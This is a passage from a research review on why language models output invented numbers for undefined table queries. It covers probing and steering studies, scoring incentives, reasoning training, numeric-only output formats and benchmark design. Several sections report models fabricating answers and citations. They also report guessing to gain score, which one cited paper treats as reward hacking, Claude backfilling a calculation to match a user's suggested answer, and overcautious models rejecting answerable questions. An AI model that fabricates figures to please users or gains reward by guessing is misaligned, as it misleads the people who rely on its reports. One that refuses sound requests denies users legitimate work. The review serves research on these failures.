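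Mistral 7B, for example, flagged 27 of 50 impossible code prompts without intervention. Du and Hu subtracted the direction, counted how many of the 27 the model then answered, and compared this with the effect of a random direction of the same size. The difference was 44 percentage points, or about 12 of the 27 prompts. The table gives each model's difference at whichever of four strengths worked best.

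| Model | Math, adding | Math, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Ten of the sixteen effects reach 30 points, the researchers' threshold for a strong result. Choosing the best steering strength after seeing the results somewhat inflates all of the effects. At the highest strength, steering turned 92% of Mistral's replies to answerable mathematics prompts into repetition or nonsense, and steering in the random direction did the same damage.

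Still, a random direction of equal size usually had much less effect at the best strengths, so the recognition direction does influence whether a model treats a request as valid. Adding the direction to answerable prompts produces false rejections, and subtracting it from flagged prompts removes correct reports. The table doesn't show a fix for the failure that matters to users, in which a model answers an impossible request. The fix would be to strengthen the signal in those cases.

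Du and Hu tried this in a broader but cruder experiment on 16 models, where a program classified the replies by their wording. At each model's best strength, steering reduced invented answers to impossible requests by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code. These figures don't subtract the effect of steering in a random direction, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But if the models had a clear signal and just failed to use it, one might expect strengthening it to help more.

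In an older version of the same experiment, which searched replies for keywords, the strengths that produced the most refusals of impossible questions also made most models reject many more answerable ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected every mathematics prompt, including the answerable ones.

### How far does the routing explanation hold?

The experiments suggest that these models probably distinguish impossible requests from answerable ones. Their hidden states usually differ between the two before they generate an answer, and changing this difference changes the answer. The stronger claim, that wrong answers are a failure of routing rather than recognition, needs evidence from the prompts that a model gets wrong. A direct test would compute the AUC for those prompts alone. If it stayed near 0.94, the routing explanation would be much more convincing.

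Some of the limits come from the method. Language models helped label the replies in the main steering experiment, and the first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every row. In one set of 37 replies first counted as successful changes, a second check rejected 10, but the headline result for that model stayed the same. Du and Hu also point out that the two comparison directions don't cover every way a model might decline to answer.

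The results don't generalize well to missing information. For questions about a paragraph that lacks the answer, adding the direction had effects of only 4 to 24 points. The reverse test was impossible to run properly because the four models flagged at most 4 of 50 such questions to begin with. East's missing revenue resembles these questions more than it resembles 84 ÷ 0, so the routing explanation may be wrong for East even if it is right for South.

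The study tested only models that anyone can download and inspect. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and none is close to the best available in late 2026. The study also does not show whether the results hold for models trained to reason at length before they answer.

### Models that reason first

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before their final answer. The models were given competition-style mathematics problems that researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or the question itself. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

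The models often reasoned in circles until they ran out of space, instead of abstaining or inventing an answer. Liu and colleagues call this cognitive fixation. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 28% and got stuck on 55%. In one invented answer, a model calculating the savings on an appliance included a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem.

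The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at points such as the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had got stuck, it correctly abstained at one or more of these points. This suggests that the models had reached the right conclusion and then continued reasoning. Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each point to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. These explanations are weaker evidence, because the researchers had already told the models that the problem was unanswerable, so the models only had to find the reason.

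Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activity during reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end. Du and Hu took their measurements before the first word of the reply, whereas these states follow pages of the model's own text. If the model has already written that a condition is missing, the probe may be picking up that sentence.

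In the proposed remedy, a program checks the probe at the end of each stretch of reasoning. When the estimated chance that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the program inserts an instruction and ends the reasoning early. The instruction forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to stop and write "I don't know" if anything it needs is missing.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems | Gives the right reason | Solves sound problems |
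|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 17% → 61% | 14% → 53% | 62% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 21% → 74% | 19% → 62% | 70% → 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 37% → 74% | 33% → 63% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% → 75% | 42% → 64% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 78% | 48% → 69% | 67% → 65% |

These are large gains for a small loss of accuracy. The instruction matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues ended Qwen3 8B's reasoning early without it, invented answers nearly doubled, from 17% to 30%, so a model that is only made to stop tends to guess. The probe also contributes. Using an intermediate answer of "I don't know" as the trigger instead raised abstention in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to only 42%, compared with 74% for the probe.

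The remedy suits missing information better than undefined requests. For an undefined request, the program would have to insert a different instruction, telling the model to report that no value exists.

### Unusual prompts and identical wrong answers

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tried an even simpler probe, which needs no examples of impossible questions. The probe averages the hidden states of answerable prompts and measures how far a new prompt lies from that average. On 50 pairs of mathematics questions, the AUC was between 0.78 and 0.84 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On ten pairs of factual questions, such as the currency of Japan against the currency of Atlantis, the difference was not statistically significant for any model. On 30 pairs of Python questions, it was significant for only one model. One of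 the Python pairs asks for the maximum of a short list and the maximum of an empty list, and the empty-list question is similar to asking for a mean over no rows.

The risk of measuring something superficial is greater here. One mathematics pair compares 17 × 19 with 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. The second question does have an answer, and differs from the first mainly in describing a number in words. Du acknowledges that unusual wording could account for some of the distance. The signal was also strongest in layers 2 to 5, which are very early layers. That would fit a reaction to odd phrasing at least as well as a recognition that no answer exists.

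Two of the study's observations do not depend on what the distance measures. When asked for the next prime after the largest prime, Llama and Qwen both had hidden states far from the average, but Qwen replied that the question had no answer and Llama invented one. Similar internal signals can therefore lead to different replies. When Du asked each model the same question five times, disagreement among the answers was a poor way to detect impossible mathematics questions, with an AUC between 0.30 and 0.62. The models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so getting the same figure again is only weak evidence that it is correct.

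### What a test with tables would need

None of these experiments used a table. Unlike the zero in 84 ÷ 0, a zero in a table may be irrelevant to the question. North's growth is still 25% even though the table also contains South's zero. To register that South has no growth rate, a model has to connect the question to the right row and column and recognize that the calculation divides by the value in that cell.

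A table version of the matched pairs could test exactly this by moving the zero and changing the question independently:

| Question | First-quarter revenue: North 120, South 0 | First-quarter revenue: North 0, South 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What was North's growth? | 25% | Undefined |
| What was South's growth? | Undefined | 50% |

Each question has a defined answer in one table and an undefined answer in the other, and each table contains one zero, so a probe that detected only a zero or a region's name would do no better than guessing. A third table with an empty cell in place of the zero would show whether the probe's signal distinguishes an undefined value from an unknown one.

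When to measure the hidden states depends on when the model sees the data. If the whole table is in the prompt, the states could carry the signal before the model writes anything. A model that writes a query from the schema alone hasn't seen South's zero yet, so researchers would have to measure its states after the database returns an error or NULL, and then check whether the model reports that result to the user or replaces it with a number.

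## Why does a plausible number come out?

Models' hidden states often differ between impossible and answerable requests, so a failure to detect the problem can't explain every unsupported number. Researchers have looked for other causes in how developers score models and train them to reason, and in how models produce text and handle the assumptions in a question. Most of the evidence comes from trivia, mathematics, citations and a video game, so applying it to a growth rate from zero requires some inference.

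### Scoring that rewards a guess

If wrong answers and blanks both score zero, a student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers put language models in the same position.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above 0. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses earns about three points more than one that always answers "I don't know," and it gives about 997 wrong dates.

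With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed before guessing pays | Expected score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 |

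Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models, and if this argument is right, each choice favours the version that guesses.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined the incentive using four models and 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

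| Model | Accuracy: alone → with safeguard | Score with a one-point penalty: alone → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Judging models by accuracy alone therefore creates an incentive to guess. The experiment doesn't show that this incentive caused these models to guess, because it did not involve retraining them under a different scoring rule.

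Another result suggests that the incentive doesn't fully explain the guessing. In some runs the prompt offered 75% or 90% of a point for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often, but all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or kept guessing even when abstaining had the higher expected score.

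### Does a guess pay when no number is right?

For East's growth, the scoring argument applies directly. A rate exists, so a guess of 0% based on the order count might be right.

For South, p is 0 for every percentage. "45%" scores zero under right-or-wrong scoring, the same as "I don't know", and loses points if wrong answers are penalized. "Undefined" gets the full point if the answer key accepts it. A model that identifies South's growth rate as undefined therefore gains no points by inventing one. The formal proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that at least one reply other than an abstention is correct. For South, that reply could only be "undefined", and only if the grader counts it as an answer.

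The same paper mentions impossible questions among those where scoring by accuracy still favours guessing when a model is uncertain. That can be true if the model doesn't know whether the question is impossible. Let u be the model's estimate of the probability that no value exists, and let p now be the chance that its number is right if a value does exist. Giving the number earns (1 − u)p on average, and answering "undefined" earns u if the key accepts it. The number therefore scores higher on average when u is below p / (1 + p), which is about 47% when p is 90%. If the key gives no credit for "undefined", the number scores higher at any u below 100%.

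Scoring can explain why a model doesn't check for a zero divisor. If one test question in 1,000 is undefined, a model that never checks loses at most 0.1% of its score. But scoring alone can't explain why a model that has found the zero still invents a percentage. There must be another cause, such as habit. A model that learns to give numbers when nearly every question has an answer may keep giving them when they don't improve its score.

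Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. It should make few errors on rules that recur throughout the text, such as the rule against dividing by zero. This part of the theory therefore fits East's unrecorded revenue better than South's growth.

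*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof from the theory of computation that no language model can be free of false output on every possible input. The proof doesn't explain why a model makes an error on a particular easy input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it combined a fixed set of answers with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a system would not invent a value for 45 / 0, because a calculator reports an error for it.

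### A habit of answering

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested something close to the missing step. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned the reward, while "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earned 0.

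The researchers then repeated the training with 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" was the correct reply. The scoring rule stayed the same, and only the mix of problems changed. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mix.

| Model | "I don't know" to unanswerable problems | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
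| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model needed a 30% mix before it abstained often. Ordinary training also made abstention less frequent. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, it lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate from 30% to 8%.

This is the most direct evidence for a habit, but the altered problems are closer to East than to South because they leave out, blur or contradict information. The models also learned to answer "I don't know" rather than "undefined", and they may have learned to decline too broadly. After training on the 10% mix, the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models abstained on 94% and 99% of unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results can't show whether the models recognized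 the factual questions as unanswerable or declined everything outside mathematics.

Changing the reward rather than the mix of problems also has an effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for identifying the missing information, and it improved at both.

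Those results count against one reply to the 2025 paper. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to generate something. A model does always generate something, but its output can be "I don't know" or "undefined". A change in training that raises a model's abstention rate from 1% to 73% changes more than style.

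### Training models to reason

Developers often teach models to reason at length through similar reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program can check. If answering is a habit, this training should strengthen it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. It counts pointing out which part of a question has no answer as abstention, so reporting that a value is undefined should qualify. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average.

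The 24% comes from only two comparisons, each between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more problems, but its abstention did not change on one set of mathematics questions and worsened on another. A similar test with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

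Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from example replies and from preferences between replies, then fell during reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On questions that lacked a necessary detail, however, abstention had already dropped sharply while the model learned from example replies, so reasoning training, which came later, can't have caused that drop. The researchers suggest that the examples included few questions of this kind, which would again produce a habit of answering.

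A system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, partly reversed the decline by describing situations in which the model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without many more inappropriate abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this solves the underlying problem. But an instruction can bring back some of the behaviour, so the training can't have removed the ability entirely. The models' reasoning also showed more uncertainty than their final answers.

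Later studies mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, using a prompt that allowed abstention. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern. Some of that reversal could come from reasoning models solving more problems rather than abstaining less.

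The reasoning models in that study identified what was missing within about the first 25% of their reasoning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) also found that reasoning models often notice a missing premise early but don't commit to that judgment, and their replies are then two to four times as long as replies to well-defined questions. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), ten steps of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, improved a reasoning model's abstention, but a probe found no change in its internal detection of missing premises. All three results suggest that the variation lies in whether the model acts on a problem it has detected.

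Letting a trained model reason before it answers differs from training it to reason. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 13 models without changing their weights. The unanswerable questions were about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the models were trained. When the models had no documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13, by an average of 14 percentage points, and significantly increased it in none. With retrieved documents, the effect varied by model. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a much smaller decrease when Qwen models reasoned about medical questions.

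In the *Minecraft* result, most of the lost abstentions became denials that the item in the question existed. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct figure is 4, but Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so it would provide 0. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures because a model can't rule out an item added after its training. Their conclusion about reasoning changes if denials are counted as abstentions instead.

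For South, denying that a growth rate exists is the correct reply. A tendency that hurts models on new *Minecraft* items might therefore help with a zero divisor, unless the model then adds a figure, as Qwen3 did. *AbstentionBench* doesn't settle this either, because none of its six categories covers values that don't exist under the rules.

Reasoning training also can't be the original cause. Older models without it, such as GPT-4, already returned answers that their tables did not support.

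### One token at a time

Another explanation is that the words a model has already written can make a number likely to come next. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In reports and news articles, a digit usually follows "the growth rate is", so a model that has written those words is likely to continue with one. It can still write "undefined" instead, but once it has written "the growth rate is 4", it would have to retract the number.

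Suppose a model opens 80% of its replies with "South's growth rate was" and the rest with "South has no growth rate". If it follows the first opening with a digit 90% of the time, it gives a number in 72% of its replies. If a program starts every reply with the first opening, that figure rises to 90%, although the model and the table are the same.

Researchers disagree about how much writing one token at a time contributes to hallucinations. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, errors arise from fitting the model to language as a whole, whatever order it writes in. They understand the temptation to blame badly chosen openings, but note that people also produce one word at a time. Writing this way could still add to the problem if a model commits to a sentence before working out whether it can be finished truthfully.

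Language models also tend to favor small digits. Many collections of real figures follow Benford's law, under which the probability that a number begins with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) confirmed this skew in a large body of training text. When models made numerical errors, the first wrong digit was skewed even more strongly toward small values. Disabling neurons linked to the bias corrected some of the errors, so the bias is probably one cause of them.

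This helps explain which number a model invents, but not why it gives a number at all. It also doesn't apply to many of the unsupported figures from tables. Gemini's mean of 3.16 and the 20% profit margin, for example, came from correct arithmetic on the wrong columns.

Research on models' internal circuits suggests instead that declining is the default and that something has to switch it off. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal features, meaning patterns of activity tied to a concept, that push the model towards replying that it can't answer. These features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport an unknown person plays, but when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he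 had not written. The researchers attribute this to the familiar name suppressing the default even though the model lacked the specific fact.

If a similar mechanism applies to tables, South's growth would be a hard case. The region is in the table, both quarters have figures and the formula is familiar, so nothing in the question would look unknown. The study did not involve tables, so this is an analogy.

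In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a step in a calculation. The model needed a cosine that it could not compute, and it wrote down a value without any sign of having calculated it. When the user suggested a final answer, the model worked backwards from that answer to choose a value for the cosine.

### Fields that accept only numbers

Software can force a model to reply with a number. Many applications ask a model to fill in a form, often in a format called JSON, in which the developer can mark a field such as `growth_pct` as required and numeric. Some systems enforce this by blocking every token that would break the format and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

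Suppose a model about to fill in South's growth assigns probabilities of 95% to "null", 3% to "4" and 2% to "0". If "null" is blocked, the probabilities become 60% for "4" and 40% for "0". The program then receives a number, even though "null" was by far the most likely output. JSON also can't represent infinity or NaN as numbers, which rules out even the results that pandas gives for division by zero.

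When a field accepts only numbers, the format is certainly the cause, because the model cannot reply with anything else. A nullable field also accepts null, so the model can return that instead. How often models would do so is less clear, and there seems to be little published research comparing the two kinds of field.

Letting models leave an answer blank is probably not enough to prevent invented values. In the *PremiseSQL* experiment, the plain prompt let models return null with a reason, but they noticed only about a third of the flawed questions. In *TrustDABench*, models could write whatever they liked and still gave unsupported answers without flagging the problem, so numeric fields can't explain those answers.

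### Going along with the question

The question "What was South's growth rate?" presupposes that South had one. Listeners usually accept such assumptions in conversation, which philosophers and linguists call accommodation. If a colleague mentions that her sister is arriving on Friday, someone who didn't know she had a sister will accept without comment that she has one. This makes conversation efficient, but a model that accommodates the question about South has to come up with a rate.

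Training could encourage this accommodation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, and developers use such ratings to train models. Accommodation also fits the most common mechanism in *PremiseSQL*, assumption injection, in which a model adds whatever would make the question answerable.

The closest experimental evidence comes from requests for citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, and the rest had been trained further to be useful assistants. Each version answered with and without a request for citations, so only the prompt changed.

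The request sharply increased invented citations in the trained versions but not in the three base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more versions. A request for a longer answer had less effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi predicted that if models invent citations because invention has earned rewards, further training would increase it most for questions where a false citation is most tempting, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that rewards for looking well sourced may be responsible, but that the models may simply be following instructions.

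The experiment is indirect evidence about accommodation, because a request for citations is an explicit instruction, while the assumption in "What was South's growth rate?" is only implied. *PremiseSQL* provides evidence from the opposite case, in which the prompt stated that every question was flawed. Models accepted that too and rejected most of the sound questions. They seem to go along with what a prompt takes for granted, whether that leads them to answer too much or too little.

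The account does not easily explain why some models contradict the user. In *DeclineCraft*, recent families such as Qwen3.5 often denied that a real item existed, which is the reverse of accommodation. Perhaps a model rejects an assumption more readily when the assumption concerns an unfamiliar name. South's growth rate involves no unfamiliar name, so deference could still be strong in that case.

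### How to separate the causes

Several of these causes could operate at once, but they differ in what should reduce the number of invented percentages for South.

| Cause | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| Guessing for points | The prompt states a penalty for wrong answers |
| Habit of answering | Training includes undefined requests, under the same scoring rule |
| Reasoning training | Experimenters use the version of the model from before that training |
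| Commitment to a half-written sentence | The reply has to state whether a value exists before giving one |
| Numeric field | The field also accepts null |
| Deference to the question | The user asks whether South has a growth rate |

If models guess to gain points, we should also expect a stated penalty for wrong answers to reduce guesses for East, where a guess might be right. Once a model has found the zero in South's row, the penalty should make little difference there, because an invented percentage scores nothing even without it.

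An experiment could vary these conditions together. Researchers would start from one base model and train four versions of it, with or without reasoning training and with or without undefined requests in the training data. Each version would answer questions about South and East under every combination of wording, stated penalty and reply format.

The design also needs a question that is hard but has an answer. The idea comes from Naboulsi's experiment, where some questions have correct citations so obscure that a model probably can't recall them. The equivalent for tables would be a growth rate that depends on figures scattered over several sheets. If models invent percentages as often for that question as for South's growth, they may be guessing whenever a calculation fails. If they invent them more often for South, difficulty alone can't be the reason.

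Combining the conditions matters because one cause may work through another. Suppose the neutral question "Does South have a growth rate for this period, and if so, what is it?" halves how often models invent a percentage when they reply freely, but makes no difference when the experimenters supply the opening "South's growth rate was". The wording would then matter mainly because it affects how the model begins its answer. If the neutral question still reduces invented percentages with that opening supplied, deference has an effect of its own.

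The neutral wording also hints that something may be wrong, so the experiment needs the same questions about North to check for false rejections.

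## Which tests reveal the failure, and which hide it?

To show that a model invents percentages, a test must include a question about an undefined percentage, and its scoring must detect an invented answer. Few tests of table skills do both. Many leave out unanswerable questions. Others include them but score a reply of "undefined" the same as a blanket refusal or a broken query.

### Tests with only answerable questions

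Most benchmarks for tables contain only questions that have answers, and some designers deliberately exclude the others. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models get figures from company reports wrong. It hides one number in a sentence and asks models to restore it from the report's tables and nearby text. In a pilot study, financial experts judged that this material did not determine 824 of 1,124 candidate numbers. The finished test includes only numbers that the material determines uniquely. It can detect a misread cell or an arithmetic error, but it does not penalize a model for always giving a number.

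Annual reports contain undefined percentages. Many companies print "NM", for "not meaningful", where a percentage change would make no sense. Zhang and colleagues made their questions by hiding numbers that had a unit or a scale such as "million", so none of the questions could come from an "NM" entry. Using these entries would take some care, because companies also print "NM" for percentages that are defined but very large because the base is tiny.

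Programs that generate test questions can filter even more directly. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) studies requests with two valid readings, and its generator discards any query with an empty result or a denominator of zero or less. This makes sense for the study's purpose, but it would remove both South's growth and the mean over regions with more than 500 orders.

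Some collections contain undefined requests by accident. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) cleaned up WikiSQL, a set of about 80,000 questions on Wikipedia tables, each with a reference query. When they ran the queries, 49.25% returned nothing. They treated this as a defect to repair and were mostly right, because 41.22% of all queries returned nothing due to mismatched capital letters. One question asks how many people attended when the opponent was "twins", but the table spells it "Twins", so summing the matching rows gives NULL although the real attendance was 23,849. Labelling every empty result in WikiSQL as an undefined request would have been wrong more than four times out of five.

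The remaining 8.03% include 1,571 questions that ask for an average over rows the query can't find, and some of these averages may be undefined in the strict sense. Pihulski and colleagues have not yet investigated the causes and are undecided whether to correct all such queries or keep some for variety. A model could not get credit for recognizing an undefined average, because the prompt allows only SQL as output.

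### Removing evidence or breaking the operation

Designers who do want unanswerable questions usually remove something, as TrustDABench's builders did with files, columns and values. For *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) left the databases unchanged and wrote questions about columns they don't have. One asks for the average "attendance capacity" of a set of shows. The table records attendance but not capacity, and a system built on GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o checking its output, averaged the attendance and returned 1326.4. The benchmark's other infeasible questions need outside knowledge or something SQL can't do, such as finding which features influence attendance.

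These questions test whether a model notices missing evidence. For many of them, comparing the question with the schema is enough. A model could get every one right and still report 45% growth for South, where nothing is missing. Three edits to North's row in the sales table show how much the choice of edit matters:

| Edit | North's growth | What a model must do to reply correctly |
|---|---|---|
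| Delete the column of Q1 revenue | Unknown | Notice that the column is absent |
| Blank North's Q1 revenue | Unknown | Look at the cell |
| Change North's Q1 revenue to 0 | Undefined | Look at the cell and see that the formula divides by it |

Only the last edit produces an undefined request.

### Controls for overcautious models

A model that rejects every request gets full marks on a test made up entirely of undefined requests. TabularMath and PremiseSQL both found models that caught most flawed questions but failed on most sound ones. This failure shows up when a test pairs each undefined request with a matching one that has an answer. If a model calls South's growth undefined both when the base is 0 and when it is 30, it hasn't recognized the problem.

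Xu and colleagues extended the matched pair to a set of three requests, which also shows why a model fails. In one set, the open request asks for the average rental price per day of some films. This could mean averaging each film's daily price, or dividing the average price by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the results are $2.00 and $1.50. The other two requests each specify one reading. A model that can't compute one of these has a problem with SQL, while a model that can compute both but returns only one for the open request has a problem with reporting.

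The researchers ran 204 such sets on two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two versions of GPT-6 (Sol and Luna). In the sets where a model computed both readings on request, it returned both for the open request only 15% to 58% of the time. These requests have two answers rather than none, so the figures don't measure how often models invent values, but the same method can be used to study that. A model that computes South's growth correctly from a base of 30 can find the right cells and apply the formula. If the same model then gives a percentage for a base of 0, poor table reading is unlikely to be the cause.

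As with the covered cells in TUBench, a zero alone must not reveal the answer, so some items with defined answers need a zero in a cell that the question doesn't use.

### What a warning measures

Telling a model that a question may be flawed usually makes it report more flaws, partly because it checks more closely and partly because it agrees with the prompt. The rate of false rejections, where the model calls a defined request undefined, helps separate the two causes. Suppose a model calls 30% of undefined requests and 2% of defined ones undefined. If a warning raises these figures to 80% and 52%, both have risen by 50 points, and the model is simply objecting more often. If they rise to 80% and 4%, the warning has helped the model find real problems.

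A test without a warning comes closest to ordinary use, since people rarely tell an assistant that their question might have no answer. But a prompt can ask for comments without suggesting that something is wrong. Xu and colleagues asked models for "any consequential assumption that the request and the supplied context do not settle". They used the same wording for clear and open requests, so it didn't reveal which were open. At most one of each model's 204 replies to the clear requests described the choice under test as still open.

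### Formats that require a number

The required format can decide the result before the model has read the question. OpenAI came across this while testing whether its models admit that they can't see a picture. It took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, removed all the images and counted how often a model tried to answer anyway. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the rates for two models, both superseded since:

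| Output rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

The newer model invented answers far more often under the strict rules. OpenAI explains that when a format instruction conflicted with abstaining, the model followed the instruction. The strict and lenient prompts may have involved different questions, but GPT-5.1 Thinking did about equally well on both, so they were probably similar in difficulty. The rate of invented answers also rose by 20 points under the lenient rules, so format doesn't explain the whole increase. If OpenAI had tested only with strict rules, the change would have looked like a much larger loss of honesty.

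When a question is about a missing chart, the value is unknown rather than undefined, but this is still some of the most direct evidence on required formats. The same conflict would arise if a prompt asked for South's growth and said "reply with a number only".

A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the data. The Decoder described an experiment in which GPT-5.1 answered questions about images it had not received. The model scored higher when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing than when the prompt told it to guess. A similar check for tables is to ask the question with no table attached. A model that still gives the right revenue for a well-known company may have memorized it.

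Coding tasks can also force a numerical answer. One task in RewardBench, a benchmark for judging replies, asks for a function that returns the second-smallest element of a list, or "None" if there isn't one. But the function must return an integer, so it can't return "None". The benchmark includes two attempts at the task. Given the one-element list [5], the attempt marked as better returns 0 and the other returns 2, neither of which is in the list.

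A multiple-choice test may not list the right answer. In one school problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the multiple-choice version doesn't list it and counts 150 as correct. If an undefined request came with five numerical options, none of them would be right, and every model would fail.

Adding "undefined" to the options solves that problem but creates others. A model that guesses at random among five options picks it 20% of the time. The option also reminds the model that a value might not exist, as a warning would, so it has to appear on the defined items too. *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step data analysis, offers the reply "Not Applicable". This fixed phrase is easy to grade, but it doesn't distinguish an undefined value from missing data or a question unrelated to the file. The benchmark's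 baselines, from early 2025, give only accuracy on easy and hard tasks (the best model on the hard ones, o4-mini, scored 14.55%), so they don't show how often any model used "Not Applicable" correctly.

### Four kinds of grader

Researchers often search replies for words that suggest a refusal, because this is cheap. Suppose a keyword list contains "undefined" and "cannot", and another grader accepts only the exact answer "undefined". Both go wrong on ordinary replies about South's growth:

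| Reply | Keyword list | Exact match | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Undefined" | Pass | Pass | A report without a reason |
| "There is no rate, because Q1 revenue was 0." | Fail | Fail | A correct report |
| "Strictly it's undefined, so I'd put it at 45%." | Pass | Fail | An unsupported number |
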